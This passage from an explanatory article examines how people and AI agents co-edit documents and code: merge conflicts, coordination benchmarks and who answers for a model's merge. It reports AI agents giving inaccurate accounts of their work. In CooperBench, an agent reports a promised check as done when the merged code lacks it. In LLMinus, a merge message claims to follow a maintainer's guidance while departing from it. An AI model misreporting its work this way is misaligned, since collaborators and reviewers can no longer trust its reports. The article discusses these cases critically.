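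ProductNow's editor therefore makes an agent ask before it writes. If a person is active in the section, the agent needs approval and, in Mani's sketch of the procedure, waits up to 45 seconds for it. The agent then requests a lease, an exclusive right to edit that section for up to 90 seconds. If the section has changed since the agent read it, the program refuses the lease and the agent must reread the section. People can't type in a leased section, but they can remove the agent at any time.

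Under these rules the agent would have had to read "except Monday" before writing its invitation, but Bob might be unable to edit his own sentence for a minute and a half. A lease that is too short expires while the model is still working, and one that is too long lets a stalled agent block the section. Each lease also covers only one section, so if Bob had added the closing day under "Tickets", the agent could still have invited visitors to come any day. Mani reports fewer conflicts with this system but gives no figures.

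Moment, the editor whose server keeps a version number for each document, lets agents edit plain files and turns their changes into suggestions. Sim's developers summarise this as not letting the agent chase a moving target. The agent can take as long as it needs because its file doesn't change while it works. Bob would see the proposed invitation next to his correction and could reject it. But someone has to read each suggestion, which can go out of date while it waits.

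### Agents that could only comment

In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) studied how people worked with more restricted agents. They gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared editor for a week. Most of the people they contacted were university staff and students. Teams wrote something they already needed to write or, if they had nothing, an essay about AI in daily life. Team members could create agents, give each a role such as reviewer, and set tasks for them. The agents could comment and propose text, but only a person could put a proposal into the document. The researchers chose this design because earlier studies had found that co-writers can take an edit as criticism.

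Participants could change each other's agents but rarely did. In the logs, which are missing for one team, the agents' own creators made 10 of the 11 changes to existing agents. One participant saw a partner's agents as more or less the same as the partner. Others did not want to find that a colleague had altered an agent they relied on.

People did find it acceptable, however, to use a colleague's agent and to act on its suggestions. They accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to comments, 48 of them in reply to a teammate's comment. People took an hour on average to accept those suggestions, compared with two minutes for suggestions they had requested themselves, though a few very long waits raise the first figure.

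Participants mostly wanted to decide when an agent ran. Only 7 of the 67 tasks they created were set to start automatically. One participant said, "I merge and I control it." When an agent worked through a whole document, it often left more comments than people wanted to read. Agents posted 376 comments this way, and people accepted only 16 suggestions from them. Two participants wanted agents to show more initiative. About a quarter of participants did not feel in control of the text, even though no agent could change it.

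Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the teams treated agents as tools rather than as team members. However, one participant said that giving a task to an agent felt nearly the same as giving it to a co-author, and another sometimes felt more in contact with the agents than with their partner on the video call.

The design may have contributed to this result, because an agent that can only leave comments is hardly a full member of a team. The researchers point out that teams could have given agents more independence through the automatic triggers and mostly chose not to, but the triggers only produced more comments. The study therefore can't show how a team would treat an agent that rewrites the team's paragraphs, as Sim's does.

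Fourteen teams over one week are also too few to compare, for example, teams with and without a boss. The study did not compare the agents with a chatbot in a separate window, although participants said they liked not having to copy text back and forth. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and participants mainly complained that the agents wrote too much. People might trust a better model with more work, or get used to agents over months.

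### How often agents' changes conflict

Agents that write code usually work on separate branches rather than in a shared live document. Each then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 of these from December 2024 to July 2025. For 79.4% of them, another agent's pull request was open in the same project at the same time.

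The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 projects and were able to attempt a git merge of the two changes for 716 pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs where both changes came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs where they came from different products. In 27% of the conflict reports, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15%, both had created the same file with different contents.

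The gap between same-product and mixed pairs may not show that mixing products causes conflicts, and Subramanian and colleagues no longer claim that it does. In their follow-up, they looked at 60 projects that had both kinds of pair. The conflict rates were 28.3% for same-product pairs and 43.3% for mixed pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. Outdated copies were again the cause. Suppose one agent's branch starts from Monday's version of a project and another's from Friday's. Their last common version is Monday's, so git counts every change made during the week as part of the second branch. If a colleague edited a file on Wednesday that the first agent also edited, the two branches conflict, even though the second agent never touched that file. The researchers managed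 to rebuild both agents' changes on the same starting version for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged without a conflict. So the 19.8% figure partly reflects differences in starting versions, and two agents that start from the same version would probably conflict less often.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge 107,026 pull requests from AI agents into their target branches, and 27.7% conflicted. Larger pull requests conflicted more often. The rate was 10% for those that changed about two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. It also varied by product, from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for Codex, though people may use the products for different work.

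Ogenrwot and Businge left out every pull request that a project had accepted, because git keeps no record of conflicts that people resolve before merging. The rest probably include many that went out of date while waiting, so the conflict rate for all agents' pull requests is presumably lower. Neither team measured people's pull requests in the same projects. In most collaborative projects, 10% to 20% of merges stop at a conflict, so it isn't clear that agents do worse than people.

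### Whether the text or the partner is the problem

A textual conflict shows that two changes clash, but not whether the agents could have avoided the clash. Mediratta and colleagues tested whether they could by varying what two Claude Opus 4.8 agents knew about each other. As before, contradictory pairs of requests need changes to the same code, and complementary pairs need code that works together.

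| What the agents knew | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about each other | 16% | 57% |
| That another agent was at work | 26% | 60% |
| The same, and they could send messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with instructions to announce and agree on each change | 32% | 77% |
| Each other's full request, with messages | 56% | 83% |
| One agent had both requests | 62% | 86% |

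Each figure is the share of pairs in which the combined code satisfied both requests. The researchers combined the code in three ways (applying both edits in turn, git's merge, and a small model that resolves conflicts) and counted a pair as a success if any of the three worked. The fourth row gives the better of two message systems. With only 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, small differences between rows could be due to chance.

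Using the small model instead of git's merge raised success on contradictory pairs by two points when the agents knew nothing about each other. Telling each agent what the other had to do, and letting them talk, raised it by 40 points. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, both halves passed their own tests but no combination passed, and nearly all of these produced a git conflict. In the rest, at least one half failed its own tests, so the agents' own coding was part of the problem. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the two halves merged cleanly but didn't work together. Many failures therefore appear during or after the merge but start with what the agents didn't know while they were writing. A stronger merging model might still repair more of them.

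A channel alone helped so little because the agents often read messages too late or not at all. They generally discussed the right code, and in 59% of the contradictory pairs they reached a concrete agreement. But they read their messages mainly at the start and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. The timeline at the beginning of this section shows the same problem, with Bob's correction in place of a message.

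When the agents knew each other's requests, they usually decided who would write the contested code. The share of runs with Git conflicts fell from 67% to 18%, and runs in which one agent was responsible for that code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, which works for two agents but defeats the purpose of having several.

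Late reading can't be the whole explanation. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark of 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects, each message went straight into the recipient's next prompt, but messages still did not significantly raise success. Of the failures examined by hand, 42% involved agents that disregarded their partner's plan, 32% involved commitments that agents broke or that their partner had no way to check, and 26% were failures to communicate at all, such as unanswered questions. In one of the commitment failures, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. The partner was working in a separate copy and could not verify the report.

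On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If features succeeded independently, at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

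Those models were from 2025. *Relic* (2026), which proposes a way of organising agents, reports *CooperBench* results with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features. One agent working alone completed 26 pairs. Two agents completed 13 in the benchmark's standard arrangement and 28 when organised by Relic. Two agents therefore still did worse than one with a newer model, until Relic's arrangement closed the gap. The lead of 28 over 26 is too small to show that two agents do better than one.

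### Dividing the work first

With a shared CRDT, coding agents would not need separate branches. Cho and Lee (2026) tried this in *AgentRoom*, where two agents write into the same files and each sees the other's text within seconds. An agent can also post progress notes and claim a file, which stops the other from claiming it. Cho and Lee compared several arrangements on one task, writing a financial ledger program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the code and scored each result from 0 to 1.

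| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate copies, the later version of each file wins | 12 | 0.46 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.54 |
| Two agents in a shared CRDT | 11 | 0.58 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 7 | 0.59 |
| The same, with claims and notes | 14 | 0.67 |

In the first row, one agent's main file silently replaced the other's, which is a lost update in code. The CRDT prevented that, but two agents using it did little better than a single agent, even with twice the computing. If both agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same point, the CRDT keeps both versions and the program no longer compiles. Claims avoid such collisions. Without them, two agents picking at random from five files would choose the same one a fifth of the time. Cho and Lee credit coordination for most of the gain, but the last increase, from 0.59 to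 0.67, is based on so few runs that it could be due to chance.

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same job twice, even when their edits don't conflict. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave agents a shared log to record what they were working on. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a log or a warning often comes too late, because agents work in seconds and may have written the conflicting code before the warning appears. The paper proposes preventing conflicts before work starts. Each task lists the parts of the project it will change, tasks that overlap don't run at the same time, and a change that others depend on goes in first.

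Subramanian and colleagues estimated how much time waiting adds by replaying the pull requests of 97 projects. Running tasks one at a time removed every case of two agents working on the same file at once, but the work typically took 167% longer. Delaying only the tasks that a model predicted would overlap removed about 92% of the cases and took 65% longer. These results come from simulations with fixed task lengths, and sharing a file is a poor proxy for a conflict. Two agents can edit one file without trouble, as Alice and Bob do when they correct different paragraphs, and they can break each other's code while working in separate files.

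## Who answers for a merge that a model made?

People are accountable for a choice if others can identify them as its source, ask for their reasons, and make them bear the consequences. Suppose Alice and Bob each work offline on the opening hours in the guide to the old house, Alice on the left version and Bob on the right:

```
base    It opens daily at 9.
left    It opens daily at 9, so come any day you like.
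right   It opens daily except Monday at 9.
```

When Alice reconnects, a language model merges the versions and drops "except Monday" because it contradicts her invitation. Alice reads the result, recognises her own sentence and accepts it. A family then drives two hours to the house on a Monday and finds it shut. Bob opens the document's history, where the merge appears under Alice's name.

This merge required a choice between changing the closing day and changing the invitation. The edits did not determine which to change, because that depended on a fact about the house. If Carol, the guide's editor, had made the choice, Bob could have found out that she made it, asked her why, and argued with her. She would have had to correct the guide, and after a few such mistakes the others would have stopped letting her merge. Knowing this would have given her a reason to check before removing a colleague's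 correction.

Bob can get a reason from the model too, but the model generates its explanation when he asks, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice. If he corrects the model, the correction normally lasts only for that session. The model also doesn't lose a job, money or a reputation over a bad merge. The company that sells it can lose money and its reputation, and it could reasonably answer for a general fault, such as a tendency to drop the shorter edit. It is harder to hold the company responsible for this particular merge, because nobody there knew about Mondays.

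The history makes this worse because Bob will conclude from it that Alice overruled him, when she didn't know there was anything to overrule. Git likewise records an author and a committer for each merge but has no field for the program that resolved the conflicts.

### What a model's reasons are worth

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, work on many separate branches, and Linus Torvalds, who started the project, merges these into the main version. In *LLMinus* (December 2025), the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed a tool to help with these merges. The tool searches the kernel's history for similar conflicts that people have resolved and puts them in a model's prompt, together with any instructions from the maintainer (the person in charge of one part of the kernel) who sent the changes.

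Levin tried it on two conflicts in changes for RISC-V processors, for which the maintainer, Paul Walmsley, had suggested resolutions. In the first, both branches had assigned numbers to new processor features, and the numbers overlapped. The model kept all the features and renumbered them from 100 to 105. In the second, one branch had reorganised the code that defines memory flags, while the other had added a flag in the old style. The model rewrote the addition in the new style. Levin notes that one resolution, apparently the first, matched Walmsley's instructions and the other did not.

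The model's message for this merge begins with a statement that it followed the maintainer's guidance. Near the end, the model describes the result as "cleaner than the maintainer's suggested diff" and gives three reasons. Anyone who read only the summary would not have known that the merge departed from the suggested diff.

Still, the reasons were useful. One was that the new code treats RISC-V the same way as two other kinds of processor, which a kernel developer can check without trusting the model. "I removed a contradiction" would also be a true explanation of the merge in the guide, but Alice still wouldn't know from it whether the house opens on Mondays. If Walmsley objected to the departure from his suggestion, he would have to raise it with whoever ran the tool.

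### Git doesn't answer for its merges either

Programmers have used git to merge their work for about twenty years without asking who answers for the result. Git also makes mistakes, such as the clean merge that removed both of two redundant calls. Nobody chose that result, and git can't justify it, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a model.

One reply is that git follows a fixed, published rule. Anyone with the three versions can work out what git did and why. A team can decide in advance whether to adopt the rule, and is responsible for that decision. For the guide, git would stop and leave the choice to a person.

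The reply is sound, but it relies on programmers knowing more than they do. Few could state git's rule exactly, and Khanna and colleagues found that the obvious guesses about it are false. A simple, public rule can also do harm, like the rule in Cho and Lee's test that keeps the later version of each file.

A team could give a model some of the same standing by fixing its version and settings so that anyone who repeated a merge would get the same text. But a repeatable merge isn't necessarily predictable. Bob can know before he edits that git will stop if he and Alice change the same line differently, but to learn what a model would do, he would have to run it on edits that Alice hasn't made yet.

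Torvalds has compared AI tools to compilers. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his sarcastic suggestion that developers should give up compilers and write assembly code to prove they understand their programs. He cares whether developers understand their work, not which tools they use. The comparison is less convincing for merges. A compiler must produce a program that behaves as the source code specifies, but Alice's and Bob's versions specify different things, and no standard determines which should take precedence.

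### The person who accepts it

The usual answer is that whoever accepts the model's work is responsible for it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." Contributors use this tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where the code came from and the right to submit it, which the page says only humans can legally do. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign off personally, and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds and fixes bugs must never send anything itself.

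The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers may reject work from anyone who can't, without reviewing it in detail. Under these rules, each submission has a named person who must be able to justify it or risk its rejection.

Academic publishing has a similar rule. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, states that AI tools cannot be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work." Because they are not legal entities, they also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how. They are "fully responsible" for the whole manuscript, including any parts an AI tool produced, according to the 2023 statement quoted in Oklahoma State University Library's *publisher policies*.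 The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

These rules suit a person who asks a model for some code or a paragraph and then submits it, but a merge also contains other people's work. If the guide were a research paper, COPE's rule would make Bob responsible for the sentence about opening every day, although he had written the opposite and never saw the merge. The rule makes sense for readers and journals, who need someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't settle what Alice owes Bob.

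The kernel's guidelines on generated content apply when a tool, not one of the people who signed off, created "a meaningful amount of content" in a contribution. In the online shop's `Order` class, Alice wrote the discount and Bob wrote the shipping cost. A model that combines them as `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;` writes almost nothing, but its merge determines what customers pay. When it drops "except Monday", it writes nothing. A rule about who wrote the text can therefore miss the model's most important choices.

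Sometimes nobody accepts each merge individually, for example when a tool merges in the background overnight. Responsibility then falls on whoever switched the tool on. That person can explain why the team uses it, but probably not why a particular merge deleted something.

### Recording that a model was involved

For part of 2026 the kernel project also required a tag on changes made with AI. These are the original form, a simpler one that replaced it, and a variant that one developer suggested:

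```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Coccinelle and sparse are conventional tools for analysing code. The third form records what the model did, so it could easily include a label for merging.

In July, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. In the same discussion, *Documentation* (2026), the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that he used the tag to know when to review a change as the work of a language model. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, pointed out that contributors would still be asked to disclose their tools under other kernel rules. Later that month, Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated the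 simpler form and reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying changes.

Levin proposed removing the tag again in October, and by then Kroah-Hartman agreed. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits counted for version 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose. The Linux kernel documentation's page on AI assistants used to have a section on the tag, but the current version does not.

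A simple calculation shows why the missing tags mattered. Let s be the share of commits made with AI, and assume that nobody adds the tag without having used AI. The share of untagged commits made with AI is then

```
(s − 0.1) / 0.9
```

This comes to 22% if s is 30%, and 44% if s is 50%. A reviewer who treated every untagged commit as human work would often be wrong. The count also left out merge commits, so it doesn't measure how often models resolve the kernel's conflicts.

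Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes, instead of in the changelog. The email reaches reviewers when they need it, which meets Kroah-Hartman's original purpose. But git stores the changelog with the code and not the email, so someone who finds a fault two years later would have to search the mailing list's archive.

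LPAR, a critical personal blog, objects that it will be hard to tell whether a language model introduced a defect. It also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable, because the US Copyright Office expects applicants to separate human work from AI-generated work. That conclusion goes well beyond the Office's guidance, and LPAR concedes that the courts have not settled the law. The guidance also allows people to claim copyright for selecting and arranging material that includes AI output. This raises an odd question about merges by a model, because the model selects and arranges words that people wrote.

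### Whether acceptance is control

Making Alice responsible works best if she can tell that the model made a choice, knows enough to judge it, and has time to do so. Few studies seem to have directly measured how closely people read machine-made merges before accepting them, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

The Linux kernel's instructions for AI assistants include a complaint that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes." This implies that some people submit a machine's findings without checking them, although the same page makes them fully responsible. The complaint includes no figures, and it concerns bug reports and fixes rather than merges.

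The tag's history suggests the same thing. Many contributors left the tag out, even though adding it took one line and an earlier version of the rules warned that omitting it could delay a change. Reviewing a change takes much more work, and outsiders can't tell a careful review from no review. The comparison is imperfect because some developers objected to the tag itself and may still review everything they send.

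Maintainers also use models to review patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a system that runs several frontier models on each patch, partly to filter out findings that a single model has made up. This may catch faults that tired people miss. But the person who accepts a change may then rely on one model's review of another's work, and models can judge altered text poorly, as Laban and colleagues found with damaged documents.

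Torvalds has a more demanding method. By Levin's account, he finds merges in Rust harder than those in C, so he first resolves a conflict himself and then looks at how it was resolved in linux-next, a test version of the kernel that combines pending changes in advance. If the two resolutions differ, he tries to learn from the difference. Since he decides before he sees the other answer, a plausible proposal can't sway him. But this method saves no time, and saving time is the main reason to use a model.

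Levin planned to use the model in a similar way, by comparing its resolutions with Torvalds's. In January 2026 Levin reported running the tool on about 40 experimental branches and building the code once the merges were complete, which can reveal some semantic conflicts. Mark Brown, another kernel developer, had warned that even if Levin's branches and linux-next started from the same input, the interesting differences between them would be hard to find among all the others. Brown suggested that Levin show people specific cases.

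For Alice, finding the choice is harder still, because the merged sentence is identical to her own. What she can see depends on which version her editor uses for comparison:

| The editor compares the merge with | Changes it highlights |
|---|---|
| Alice's version | None |
| The base | The invitation added |
| Bob's version | "except Monday" removed and the invitation added |

Alice can see the problem only by opening Bob's version, which she has little reason to do. Git's standard view of a merge also leaves out passages where the result is the same as one of the two versions, and those are where the merge may have dropped someone's edit.

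A final click therefore doesn't guarantee much control, and some people who had the final say in Lehmann and colleagues' study did not feel in control. Because Alice accepted the merge, Bob has someone to ask, and she can fairly be blamed for not checking it. But it would be wrong to treat her as having decided that the house opens on Mondays.

### Keeping the choice visible

A better tool would show Alice and Bob what the model decided. Some existing designs help with this, although their designers were mostly trying to solve other problems.

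According to the notes on jzhao.xyz, authors in Upwelling, an experimental editor from Ink & Switch, always write in a layer, and an unmerged layer is a draft. Edits in one draft don't appear in another. McKelvey and colleagues designed this so that co-authors could work privately and share drafts when ready. Each draft has a title, so a reviewer can read its changes together as one piece of work with a stated purpose.

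A model could use the same arrangement, putting its merge in a third draft for both Alice and Bob to review. If Bob's draft were called "Add closing day" and Alice's "Friendlier opening hours", Bob's title would make it easy to spot that the merge had left out the closing day. But this depends on Bob choosing a helpful title and on somebody reading the third draft. If Alice alone can approve it, Bob may not learn of the omission until a visitor complains.

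Suggestions work on a smaller scale. The model proposes each change beside the existing text, and nothing enters the document until a person accepts it. This protects the existing text, but if that text is Alice's sentence and the model's merge keeps it, there is no change to suggest or reject. The editor would have to show Bob the merge as a change to his own version.

An editor can also record the model as a separate contributor. Sim's editor already distinguishes an agent's edits from a person's, since undo affects only the person's own. If the model had its own identity, Bob could see that it had made the choice, and Alice could say truthfully that she had only approved it. Labelling each word isn't enough, because a deleted phrase leaves nothing to label, so the history must also record who or what removed it. The record will still be incomplete if Alice pastes in a merge from a chatbot,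 because the editor will record it as hers.

Ink & Switch built a more readable history in a later project, Patchwork. Its timeline looks like a chat. A model summarises each set of edits, people add notes, and a merged branch appears as a single prominent item. Alice could add the note, "Used a model to combine our opening hours, Bob please check." After several weeks of use, the researchers found the short AI summaries more helpful for understanding edits than any other display of changes they had tried.

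That is encouraging, but it comes from a small group using its own tool, and the group wasn't testing whether the summaries left anything out. "Combined two edits to the opening hours" would be an accurate summary of the merge that lost Monday. If Bob reads only the summary, he relies on one model's summary of what another model did. Patchwork also shows an entirely different timeline when a user switches branches, a behavior its designers wanted to improve, so Bob's original edit may be in one timeline and the merge in another.

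### Proving what the history was

A visible history is useful only if people can trust it. Cottone, Kaviani and colleagues (2026), in *Acumen*, designed an encrypted editor for groups that can't trust the server or even all of their own members. Acumen uses a CRDT in which each character carries the identifier of the user who inserted it. Each user's edits also form a chain:

```
h(n) = H(H(edit n), h(n − 1)),   with h(0) = 0
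```

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Bob's fingerprint after three edits therefore depends on all three and on their order. Every edit someone sends also includes the fingerprints of the edits they have received from others.

Suppose Bob's third edit reads "except Monday" in the copy he sends to Alice and "except Tuesday" in the copy he sends to Carol. When Alice next edits the document, her message includes her fingerprint for Bob's third edit. That fingerprint doesn't match Carol's, so Carol's editor rejects the message, and Alice and Carol discover that their histories differ.

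Verifying the document is harder for new members. If Dana joins the project, she could check the document by replaying its whole history, but then she would see everything the others had deleted. Acumen instead gives her a snapshot, and she compares its fingerprint with signed fingerprints from the existing members. Each deleted character leaves an empty marker with a scrambled value, which lets her recompute the fingerprint without revealing the character. In the researchers' tests, 25 people could each type 60 words a minute with almost no slowdown.

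Acumen protects against false snapshots and against members who send different edits to different people, but it doesn't require anyone to give reasons for their edits. If a model uses Alice's account, its edits carry her identifier, so the group would have to give the model its own account to tell their edits apart. Acumen also deliberately erases the contents of deleted text. If the model deleted "except Monday", the history could prove that a deletion took place, but Dana couldn't use it to recover the words. A group might have good reasons to hide old drafts from newcomers, but erasing deleted text can also hide an edit that the model dropped.

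None of these designs by itself ensures that Bob learns what happened to his edit. A merge tool could do this fairly simply by comparing the result with each author's version and sending each author a list of their edits that did not survive. Bob's list would have one item, the phrase "except Monday", which is no longer in the guide. The comparison would produce some false alarms, because a reworded edit can look like a missing one. The tool could also hold the merge back until Bob replied, though the team would have to decide how long to wait and who could approve the merge if he had left the project.
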